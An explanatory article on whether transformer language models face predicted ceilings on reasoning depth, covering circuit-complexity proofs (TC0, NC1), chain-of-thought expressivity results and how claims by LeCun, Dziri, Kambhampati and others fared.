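# Predicted ceilings on language model reasoning depth and how they fared

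## What was predicted, and what "depth" means

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Almost all of them use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Between 2022 and 2024, several influential papers and talks argued that this design puts a ceiling on reasoning. They predicted that transformers would fail at problems that take many steps, each depending on the one before, such as long multiplication, logic puzzles and planning. Some of these predictions covered only the models of the day, while others covered every transformer that anyone would ever build.

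In September 2024, developers began to release models that write out long stretches of working before they answer, and scores on many multi-step problems rose steeply. By July 2026, when Quanta Magazine published *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a general-purpose model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and researchers still disagreed about how to interpret what such models do. How the predicted ceilings fared is a narrower and easier question, but it has several answers because the predictions did not all refer to the same ceiling.

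### One pass, one token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each input token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between positions in the text, and a second operation then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

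Developers fix the number of layers when they build the model. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96, according to The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*. A question about the capital of France passes through the same 96 layers as a question that requires following a chain of a thousand clues. A longer input requires more computation, but the extra operations run in parallel within each layer, so the number that can run in sequence stays the same.

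The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the input and runs the network again on the longer text. The only other information carried over is what the model could recompute from that text. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an online essay, says "There is not some hidden 'mind state' of the thing." Each written token therefore also serves as memory. If a model has written "63, carry 6", the next pass can start from the 6 and use all its layers for the next step. Writing a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes in sequence, each able to use the results of the earlier ones. A model that writes before answering can therefore do far more serial work than one that must answer immediately.

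A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and can read back. At first users had to ask for one. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison traces the trick of telling a model to "think step by step" to a May 2022 paper. Experimenters also used scratchpads, chains of thought in a fixed format that spell out the steps of a particular algorithm.

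On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for output that scores well, whereas a language model's basic training rewards it for predicting existing text. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI also reported that o1 had learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, and to try a different approach when one was not working. Two of the predictions assume that models cannot do this.

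The basic mechanism did not change. o1 generates its reasoning as tokens, most of them hidden from the user, and each token still comes from one forward pass.

### Depth, width and size

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the vague phrase "many steps" with a measure called reasoning depth. It represents an algorithm's run on a particular input as a graph. Each value the algorithm handles is a node, with arrows leading into it from the values that produced it. The graph starts with the input digits and ends with the answer. A node's layer number is the length of the longest path to it from any input, and the reasoning depth is the largest layer number in the graph. These layers are unrelated to the layers of a transformer.

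Their illustration is 7 × 49, done by the long multiplication that children learn at school.

| Layer number | Calculation | New values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | read the digits | 7, 4, 9 |
| 1 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 | 63, 28 |
| 2 | split 63 into digit and carry; split 28 likewise | 3 and 6; 8 and 2 |
| 3 | add the carry: 8 + 6 | 14 |
| 4 | split 14 into digit and carry | 4 and 1 |
| 5 | add the carry: 2 + 1 | 3 |
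| 6 | join the digits 3, 4, 3 | 343 |

The longest path, 9 → 63 → 6 → 14 → 1 → 3 → 343, has six arrows, so the depth is 6. With this method, you need the carry from 63 before you can add 8 and 6, and the carry from 14 before you can find the leading 3. Calculating 28 is also a step, but it can happen at the same time as calculating 63, so it doesn't increase the depth.

Width describes how much of the computation happens in parallel. Dziri and colleagues define it by the distance from the digits, counted in arrows along the shortest route, at which the most values lie. For 7 × 49 that distance is two arrows, where there are four values (3, 6, 8 and 2). They intend width to measure how many values a solver must keep track of at once. They also use average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth, which for 7 × 49 is 14/6, or about 2.3.

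Problem size is the amount of input, in this case one digit times two digits. In multiplication, size, width and depth tend to grow together, which makes it hard to tell which of them makes a model fail. In other problems, they don't always grow together. Checking whether a list of a thousand numbers contains a 7 has a depth of about 2, because one can make all the comparisons at once and then combine the results. A treasure hunt with a thousand notes, each giving the location of the next, has a depth of about a thousand. The two problems are the same size, but a forward pass with a fixed number of layers is far better suited to the first.

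Depth depends on the algorithm as well as the problem. Someone who notices that 49 is one less than 50 can work out 7 × 49 in three steps (49 → 50 → 350 → 343), and someone who remembers the answer needs only a single lookup. Dziri and colleagues therefore call depth a proxy for the amount of multi-step reasoning a task requires. They also suspected that language models take such shortcuts all the time. *Faith and fate*, a plain-language summary (Dziri, 2023), describes the models as collapsing the depth of a problem by matching it to patterns in their training data. So a right answer to a deep problem is weak evidence of deep reasoning until researchers have ruled out a shortcut, usually by testing on problems longer or deeper than any in training.

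### The five predictions

1. One forward pass cannot do deeply serial work. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what shallow circuits can, which rules out exact solutions to planning and several other problems if some unproved conjectures of complexity theory hold. The exclusions apply to large enough inputs, and the proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

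2. Models match patterns and fail beyond the complexity they trained on, and writing out the steps does not cure this. Dziri and colleagues concluded as much in 2023 from tests of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a dynamic programming problem, among them tests of GPT-3 after training on scratchpads.

3. Errors compound until long answers are almost surely wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct at (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the probability that any one token leaves the set of correct answers; the slides are those of LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT. The formula assumes that errors strike independently and that no later token can repair an earlier one.

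4. Language models cannot plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, held that autoregressive models, meaning those that generate one token after another, "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification", and they relied in part on *PlanBench* (2022), their group's collection of planning tests. "By themselves" excludes systems in which a separate, reliable program checks each plan.

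5. Language models cannot correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 mostly did worse after reviewing their answers without outside feedback. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, reported a similar decline when GPT-4 checked its own work on an arithmetic game, graph colouring and planning.

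### Three kinds of limit

Much of the disagreement over these predictions comes from confusing different kinds of limits. Suppose a model is told which of five cups has a ball under it, then given a written list of swaps and asked where the ball ends up.

A forward-pass limit bounds what a model can compute without writing intermediate steps. Suppose the model gets the list of swaps and must name the ball's final position in its next token. The model has a fixed number of layers, so if a standard conjecture about circuits is right, it will fail when the list is long enough. The limit no longer applies if the model may write down the ball's position after every swap.

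A token-budget limit comes from how much a model is allowed to write, or can write reliably. If a model writes one line for each of a million swaps but is allowed only 100,000 tokens, it cannot get past the first tenth of the list. Its developers could raise the allowance, but if the model makes an error on one line in 10,000, it will make about a hundred errors over the full list and need some way to catch them.

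An in-principle limit is one that no amount of writing or training could remove. The standard example is the halting problem: no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. This limit applies to everything that computes, including language models, so it gives no reason to think they are worse at reasoning than other software.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a forward-pass limit and explicitly excluded models that read their own output. LeCun's formula is about token budgets, since it predicts a lower chance of a correct answer with every token written. In the same MIT slides, LeCun also objects that language models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output, which is a forward-pass limit. Writing more steps relieves the shortage of computation but, if the formula holds, makes the answer less likely to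 be right. A critic can hold both views, but only measurements can settle which effect is larger.

Kambhampati and colleagues also blur the line between time per token and time per answer. They argue that a system which takes constant time to produce each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own, and they invite the reader to ask a model whether some theorem follows from a set of premises in first-order logic. That problem is only semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can eventually confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". They ask whether the model will take longer over a harder case. They are right that it will not if the answer is one token. But a model that writes fifty tokens on an easy question and ten thousand on a hard one takes longer over the hard one, even if its time per token is constant. They anticipate this reply in a footnote and dismiss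 it in a sentence, saying that a chain of thought changes the nature of the prompt or the training. That may be so, but then their claim applies only to one way of using language models, not to what they can do in general.

### How firmly the authors spoke, and how to score them

Huang and colleagues hedged the most. Their title ends in "Yet", and their conclusion speaks of "current LLMs" and calls hopes of self-correction overly optimistic "so far", so a later model that does correct itself would not contradict their finding. Merrill and Sabharwal stated exact conditions for their theorem and labelled as speculative the broader claim that any equally parallel design will have similar weaknesses. Dziri and colleagues hedged less consistently. They wrote cautiously that transformers "could be inherently limited" on complex tasks "out-of-the-box". But they also suggested that generating one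 token after another creates a fundamental challenge that step-by-step instructions cannot resolve, and Dziri repeated this in the plain-language summary without the word "suggest".

The statements about planning and compounding errors were categorical. Kambhampati and colleagues used the word "cannot" about autoregressive models as a class. They allowed one exception, on self-critique. They saw no reason to expect useful criticism from models unless training included "corrections data" as well as correct data. LeCun's slide reads "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and describes the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

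In conversation LeCun seems to have been less absolute. An attendee's notes on his May 2023 talk, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), record that a planner or a chain of thought on top of a language model could solve the problem. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that he granted in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors is a strong assumption. But he kept the formula and the word "doomed" in his slides for the Harvard version of the talk, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), and PPC Land reports the same argument from a New York University seminar in September 2025. In April 2026 he was still telling an audience that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

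Because the wording is so uneven, scoring the claims fairly takes two judgements. The first judges each claim as worded, including every hedge and condition, which helps some predictors and hurts others. Huang and colleagues wrote "yet", so later models can't refute their claim. LeCun's condition, "without a major redesign", protects him much less than it might seem to, because the MIT slides also set out the redesign he wanted, which was to abandon generative models and use reinforcement learning only as a fallback when planning goes wrong. The developers of reasoning models kept the generative design and added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so any success they have had can hardly count as his redesign. Similarly, a reasoning model that produces a valid plan with no checker attached has planned by itself in Kambhampati and colleagues' sense, even if its developers used automatic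 checkers during training.

The second judgement assesses the strongest defensible form of the claim, since a narrower version can survive when the slogan fails. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) provides an example for compounding errors. The exponential curve assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. Without those assumptions, the prediction weakens, often dramatically. The defensible claim is then that models recover too rarely for long answers to come out right, which researchers can test by measuring how often models recover. A claim gets no credit if it has been narrowed to something nobody disputed, such as that a model which makes enough uncorrected mistakes will end up with a wrong answer.

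## Proofs about what one forward pass can compute

A fixed number of layers suggests a ceiling on serial work, but this alone proves little about what a transformer can compute, because one wide parallel step can sometimes replace many small serial ones. For example, a search for a 7 among a thousand numbers can check them all at once. To prove a ceiling, researchers needed a model of computation that measures depth separately from the total amount of work, and complexity theorists already had one in the circuit. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue that circuits suit transformers better than the older hierarchy of grammars and automata, which fits machines that process the input one state at a time.

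### Circuits, TC0 and NC1

A circuit is a network of simple logical operations, called gates, with no loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes one bit from the bits that reach it, and the last gate gives the answer. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from the input bits to the answer. Gates on the same level can act simultaneously, so depth corresponds to how long the computation takes and size to how much hardware it uses.

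A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study a whole problem with a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and tests whether at least k, or at most k, are ones. A single gate can therefore test whether more than half of a million bits are ones. AND, OR and NOT gates are special cases (AND on m bits tests for at least m ones). If the circuits can use only these three, the class shrinks to AC0, which does not include the majority problem.

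NC1 allows only two inputs per gate, but lets the depth grow in proportion to log n. Log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, about 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can compute the same function as a threshold gate. Theorists conjecture, but have not proved, that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0.

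### Why a transformer fits inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every transformer with a fixed number of layers and "log precision", some TC0 circuit family computes exactly the same function. Log precision means that on an input of n tokens, every number inside the network takes up at most a constant times log n bits. For a million tokens and a constant of 1, that is 20 bits, which is enough to identify any position in the text but far too few to store the text itself.

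The log-precision assumption prevents a network from packing its whole input into the digits of one number, which unlimited precision would allow. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything computable had assumed infinite precision. Real hardware is more limited than log precision, since it uses 16 or 32 bits per number however long the prompt is. With a constant number of bits, the bound tightens to AC0, according to *LED* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model.

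The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit one layer at a time. Some of the transformer's operations involve only a few numbers, such as computing how much one position should attend to another. Their input is c log n bits long for some constant c, so it can take only n^c different values. A circuit can hold a lookup table for that many values, with one AND gate to recognise each possible input and OR gates to collect the output. The table has depth 3 however complicated the operation is.

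Attention also has to add up contributions from all n positions. A lookup table for that would be astronomically large. But threshold circuits can add n numbers of this length, with the usual rounding, in a constant depth that Merrill and Sabharwal call d⊕. One transformer layer requires three lookups and two such additions, so its circuit has depth 9 + 2d⊕. A transformer with d layers, plus one lookup to turn tokens into numbers, gives a circuit of depth

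3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d.

For GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the formula gives a depth of 867 + 192d⊕. It does not include the input length n, so the depth is the same for inputs of any length.

The paper also shows that one simple program can print the circuits for every input length. Without this condition, called uniformity, a circuit family could have answers built into its wiring, even to problems that no algorithm can solve, so comparing it with ordinary algorithms would mean little.

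### Composing permutations of five objects

The standard example of a problem thought to lie just beyond TC0 is a harder version of the cups and ball. The task is to find the final order of five objects in a row after following a list of n instructions for rearranging them.

A solver can't just count how often each instruction occurs, because the order of the instructions matters. For example, suppose instruction P swaps the first two objects in a row, and instruction Q moves the last object to the front. Starting from ABCDE, P gives BACDE and then Q gives EBACD. In the opposite order, Q gives EABCD and then P gives AEBCD.

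The obvious method follows the list from start to finish and has a reasoning depth of n. A faster method merges each pair of neighbouring instructions into one, then repeats, so a list of a thousand instructions shrinks to 500, then 250, and to one after ten rounds. There are only 120 ways to rearrange five objects, so a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every possible merge. The merges form a balanced tree of logarithmic depth, which puts the problem in NC1. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same tree for a puzzle about tracing five lines that cross one another.

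In the 1980s David Barrington gave a strong reason to doubt that any method needs only a constant number of rounds. He showed that lists of rearrangements can imitate every circuit in NC1. The central trick is to take two rearrangements whose order matters, perform the first and then the second, then undo the first and then the second. Suppose bit A switches the first rearrangement and its undoing on or off, and bit B does the same for the second. If either bit is 0, the remaining steps cancel out and the objects return to their original order. If both are 1, the objects end up in a different order, so the list computes A AND B.

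With five objects, one can choose two rearrangements that each cycle through all five places and whose combined effect does too. This allows the trick to be nested, once for each level of the circuit. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth log n becomes a list of about n² instructions, which is still polynomial. Composing five-object permutations is therefore NC1-complete, meaning that a TC0 circuit for it would yield TC0 circuits for everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

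With four objects, the nested trick stops working after a few levels because it leaves every object in its place. Composing permutations of four objects is in TC0, so the ceiling excludes only some kinds of state tracking.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes this boundary using four levels of computer program, which differ in how they change variables. At the easiest level, the program sets each variable once and never changes it. At the second, it can overwrite variables with new values, and at the third, it can update a variable from its own old value, as in x = x + 5. At the hardest level, variables can take each other's values, as in swapping x and y. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the hardest level is the only one that log-precision transformers cannot express. The paper proves that an idealised form of attention can handle the other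 three. It also covers Gated DeltaNet, a rival design that carries a running state from token to token and, in one version, can express all four levels. The ceiling therefore applies to transformers but not to every neural network that predicts text.

The example matters less in practice because the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. Suppose each position in a transformer first combines its own instruction with the one before it, then combines that result with the result two places back, then four, then eight. After k such steps, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^k instructions. A transformer whose number of layers grew with log n could use this method on lists of any length n. GPT-3 has a fixed 96 layers, but even at two layers per doubling, that would be enough for a list of 2^48 instructions (about 280 trillion), which is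 far longer than any context window.

Training may not find such a method. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, transformers trained directly on the paper's tasks failed to learn the hardest level even at the lengths they had trained on, and failed to extend the easiest level to longer inputs. In theory, a transformer can solve the easiest level, so the TC0 ceiling can't explain the second failure.

### Looking up a grandparent

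The main theorem of *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) does not depend on any unproved conjecture. The paper is about function composition, in which the result of one lookup becomes the input to the next. Examples include finding a person's grandparent in a family tree, or naming the profession of John's mother from a prompt that lists everyone's mother and then every mother's profession.

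The proof involves three imaginary people. Grace has the table of mothers, Faye has the table of professions, and Xavier needs to find the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace sends the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, so she has to send her whole table. If there are n mothers and n possible professions, this takes n log n bits. If she sends fewer, at least two different tables produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which of them she has, so he will get some question wrong.

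One layer of attention faces the same bottleneck. At the position that must produce the answer, each attention head (one of several attention units working in parallel) computes a weighted average over all the tokens. Faye's part of the prompt contributes only d numbers (a weighted sum) and a total weight to that average, where d is the size of the head's output. With H heads and p bits per number, Faye's contribution is H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n log n, the layer must fail on some prompts. Peng and colleagues also showed that if the contribution falls short by R bits, the error rate over random tables and questions is at least R/(3n log n).

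A layer with 100 heads, 100 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has a limit of 161,600 bits, so the theorem applies to tables with more than about 12,000 entries. At 24,000 entries, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. The guaranteed rate never exceeds one third, however large the tables are.

The theorem covers only one layer. With two, the first can fetch the name of John's mother and the second can use that name to look up her profession. Peng and colleagues say that their results "break down for multiple layers", though they call composition "an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture" in their introduction. They suspected that deeper networks share the weakness, but for a model with 96 layers this is a conjecture, supported by a few wrong answers from chatbots.

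### More layers

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the argument to any fixed number of layers, again without assuming an unproven conjecture. Their task is a chain of L lookups in which the table needed last comes first in the prompt. They consider decoders, the kind of transformer behind prominent chatbots, in which each position can use only the text before it. The network therefore can't use the later tables when it processes the first one. Chen and colleagues proved that L layers are not enough unless the network's width grows as a power of the prompt length. A small network with L + 1 layers can do the task, and so can a single-layer network that writes out L intermediate steps.

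The proof depends on the restriction on which tokens a position can use. An encoder, a transformer in which every position can use the whole text, needs only about log L layers for the same task. Proving a comparable limit for encoders would require a breakthrough in the theory of circuits.

The theorem is extremely weak as a prediction about real models. It applies when the product Hdp (heads × numbers per head × bits) is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L). For two layers, that power is 1/256. The layer in the example above has an Hdp of 160,000, so the theorem would cover two such layers only for prompts of more than about 10^1,332 tokens. It also doesn't cover networks whose depth grows with log n, because it allows only about log log n layers. Chen and colleagues did prove that, for some tasks, one more layer or a few written steps exponentially reduce the size of network required,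 which earlier researchers could show only by assuming a conjecture.

### Multiplication is below the ceiling

Both papers offered their theorems as an explanation for what Dziri and colleagues had found, including the failures at multiplication. Peng and colleagues did so with a separate argument that covers any fixed number of layers. They showed that a forward pass needs only about log n bits of memory. Under standard conjectures about memory, it follows that no transformer can reliably evaluate large circuits given in its prompt. They described multi-digit multiplication as an example of circuit evaluation.

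That description is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A solver for circuit evaluation must handle every possible circuit, including very deep ones, whereas multiplication requires only one circuit for each length of number, and a shallow one exists.

Long multiplication of two n-bit binary numbers produces n rows, each of which is either a shifted copy of the first number or all zeros. One level of AND gates can produce all the rows at once, and the rows must then be added.

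The columns can be split into blocks that are log n columns wide. Within a block, the n rows add up to less than n², which takes at most 2 log n bits to write, so each block's total extends into the next block but no further. There are fewer than n² possible totals, so threshold gates can test for all of them at once. Placing the totals of the odd-numbered blocks side by side forms one long number, and doing the same with the even-numbered blocks forms another, which leaves only two numbers to add.

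A circuit can also find all the carries in that last addition at once. A carry enters a column exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. The number of levels in the whole procedure doesn't depend on n, so multiplication is in TC0.

Dziri and colleagues' measure of reasoning depth grows with the number of digits because they applied it to the school method of multiplication. The TC0 theorem is about the best possible circuit, so it did not predict that GPT-4 would fail to multiply four-digit numbers, or numbers of any other length.

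This means the explanation for the multiplication failures has to come from somewhere else, such as how the models learned. It doesn't prove that a given transformer can multiply. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether transformers can do everything in TC0, although they constructed one that runs any TC0 circuit described in its prompt.

Logic grid puzzles, another of Dziri and colleagues' tasks, amount in their general form to satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. If the usual conjectures hold, no transformer can solve all large instances in one pass. This limit isn't specific to transformers, because no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them all either unless P = NP.

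### Is TC0 really smaller than NC1?

Merrill and Sabharwal's bound is proved, but most claims about what lies beyond it depend on unproven assumptions. Permutation composition is out of reach only if TC0 ≠ NC1. Their claim that one forward pass cannot solve linear equations exactly needs only the weaker assumption that some problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0, so it could hold even if TC0 and NC1 are equal.

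The conjecture was open on 10 August 2026, when *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of research problems, was last checked. The entry describes how close a proof may be. To compute parity (whether the number of ones is even), a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, with c about 2.41. At depth 3 that is roughly n^1.07. A bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem would prove that TC0 ≠ NC1 if it held for every c above 1. A proof that evaluating logical formulas takes at least n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth, for some fixed ε above zero, would also be enough.

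Since then, AI systems have settled several old questions in complexity theory, but apparently not whether TC0 and NC1 are different. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results that OpenAI had published by 7 October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their headings mentions a separation of TC0 from NC1. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no algebraic circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent, a matrix function similar to the determinant. Algebraic circuits add and multiply numbers, whereas ordinary circuits operate on bits.

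The result does not carry over to TC0. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean circuits, which work on bits, so a task that is too hard for algebraic circuits may still be feasible for Boolean ones. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reported that OpenAI's November work on matrix multiplication included a lower bound for Boolean circuits, the first to grow faster than n for a problem of its kind. But that bound is n times a power of log n, which is smaller than n^(1+ε) for large n. *Applicative theories can count* (2026), a logic paper from November, still lists whether TC0 and NC1 differ as an open problem, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, from the same month, states its results "assuming" that they do.

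Wide belief in a conjecture is also slightly weaker evidence for it than it was in 2022. Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long satisfiability takes to solve. Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP had raised it to 96%. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the permutation example would no longer show a limit of transformers, although the TC0 bound would still hold.

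Either way, the theorems stand, but they restrict only what a model can answer without writing intermediate steps.

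## Proofs about how much written reasoning a problem needs

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm by writing tokens and reading them back, using about one token per step of the algorithm.

### Running a program one token at a time

The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a fixed set of internal states. At each step, the machine uses its current state and the symbol under the head to look up a rule in a fixed table. The rule gives the symbol to write in the cell, the direction to move the head, and the next state. A Turing machine can run any program that a laptop can, but more slowly.

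A transformer has nowhere to store the tape, since only the text passes from one token to the next. So it writes a log of changes, with one token per step for the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Before it can write the next token, it has to work out which symbol is under the tape head. Suppose the log so far has three steps:

| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
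| 1 | 0 | A | right |
| 2 | 1 | B | right |
| 3 | 2 | C | left |

The network first adds up the moves (1 + 1 − 1 = 1), which puts the tape head over cell 1. It then finds the most recent step at which the tape head was over cell 1 (step 2) and copies the symbol from that step, B. With that symbol and the current state, which is in the newest token, the network can look up the rule. If the tape head has never been over a cell, the cell is blank. The machine's input is on a separate tape, which the network reads directly from the prompt.

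Attention computes averages, not sums, so at the i-th token the network gets the cell number x divided by i, and the same cell has a different value at different tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal got around this with normalisation, an operation in every transformer layer that rescales a list of numbers to a standard length. The pair (x/i, 1/i) points in the same direction as (x, 1), so rescaling cancels i. Two rescaled pairs are then identical exactly when they stand for the same cell, and attention can search for the match.

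All this takes a constant number of layers, however long the computation is. A program that runs for t steps therefore needs t tokens, plus the tokens to write out its result.

The proof assumes log precision, now relative to the combined length of the prompt and chain. It also assumes that each attention head divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, whereas the softmax attention in real models gives every position some weight. This idealisation seems to matter little. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that similar constructions produce the same tokens under softmax attention if one scales up the attention scores enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 proof that softmax transformers with log precision can simulate any Turing machine.

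### How much each length of chain can do

The comparison also works in the other direction, because an ordinary computer can run a transformer. With n tokens of input and t tokens of chain, there are n + t passes, and each compares one token with at most n + t others. A computer can therefore solve anything the model can solve with t tokens in about (n + t)² operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Merrill and Sabharwal combined such bounds into a series ordered by chain length.

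| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | Only problems that need about log n bits of working memory |
| In proportion to n | Every regular language, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the class P |

Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Suppose a model reads a million tokens and then writes 20, each of which is a 0 or a 1. Only about a million chains are possible. A circuit can test all of them at once, find the one the model would have written, and output its answer. This makes the circuit larger but not deeper, so the model is still doing shallow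 computation.

A regular language is a set of inputs that a machine can recognise by reading each one once, from left to right, while remembering only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The permutation example from the previous section fits this description, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders of five objects. A model that writes down the current order after every instruction needs about a thousand tokens for a thousand instructions. One forward pass can't work out the final order for instruction lists of every length unless TC0 and NC1 are equal.

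P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. It includes solving linear equations and checking whether a route exists between two points in a network. The result that transformers with polynomially long reasoning chains can solve exactly the problems in P was the first to match a type of transformer precisely to a standard complexity class.

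Li and colleagues proved a similar result by simulating circuits. Each token gives the output of one gate, and attention fetches the two earlier values that the next gate needs. Simulating a circuit of T gates takes about T tokens, however deep the circuit is. This works even if every number inside the network has a fixed number of bits. However, the network needs a separate set of weights for each input length, because its position encodings contain the circuit's wiring.

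They also trained small transformers to compose permutations of five objects. One group learned to write the intermediate results and read them back. Another was trained to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back, so it got the same information in training without the extra serial computation. Only the first group solved the task well. The other models were mostly about 20% accurate, which is what guessing a number from one to five would give.

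### How short can a chain be?

If every algorithm for a problem takes at least T steps, a transformer can't solve it with a chain much shorter than T/n², since running the transformer would otherwise be a faster algorithm. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, point out that this bound is rarely useful. Researchers have proved very few lower bounds on running time for specific problems in P, and dividing a bound below n² by n² leaves less than one step. Theorists have had to assume a more restricted kind of attention to prove anything stronger.

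Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, assumed unique hard attention, in which each attention head copies information from exactly one position. They proved worst-case bounds that don't depend on any conjecture:

- The parity of N bits (whether the number of ones is even or odd) needs a chain at least proportional to N.
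- So does the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers. A chain of about N log N tokens is enough for the whole product.
- So does the median of N numbers.
- Finding out whether a directed graph with E edges and V vertices has a path between two given points needs at least about E log V tokens. This is more than the number of edges, but it is still proportional to the input length, because writing down each edge takes about 2 log V bits.

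Each attention head looks at only one bit, but which bit it looks at can depend on the whole input. A single head can therefore check whether a million bits are all ones by attending to a zero if there is one. So the fact that every bit affects parity is not enough to show that parity needs a long chain.

The proof fixes a small fraction of the input bits so that they draw the heads' attention and every number in the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing those few bits as well, for each token in the chain, determines the whole chain and the answer. If the chain is short compared with the input, most of the input bits are still free. But flipping any one of them would change the parity, so no short chain can compute it.

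Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity, with inputs of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when they wrote the running parity after every one, two or three bits, but failed when the gaps were longer.

Tomlinson and colleagues used a different restriction, called a bounded attention prefix oracle or BAPO. It cuts the text at any point and limits what can cross from the first part to the second: a summary of a few bits, written without knowledge of the second part, and a few individual tokens. The limits stay the same as the input grows. Under this restriction, three problems need chains at least proportional to the input length:

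- majority, or whether a list of bits contains more ones than zeros;
- triplet matching, or whether two numbers in a list add up to zero with the last one, in clock-style arithmetic;
- reachability in a directed graph.

For each problem, the proof constructs pairs of inputs that have different answers but that the network cannot distinguish at any step of a short chain of reasoning. The network therefore writes the same chain and gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

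Some hard BAPO problems need only a short chain. Following k pointers through a table of n entries takes only k tokens, even if n is much larger. The treasure hunt from the first section is one example.

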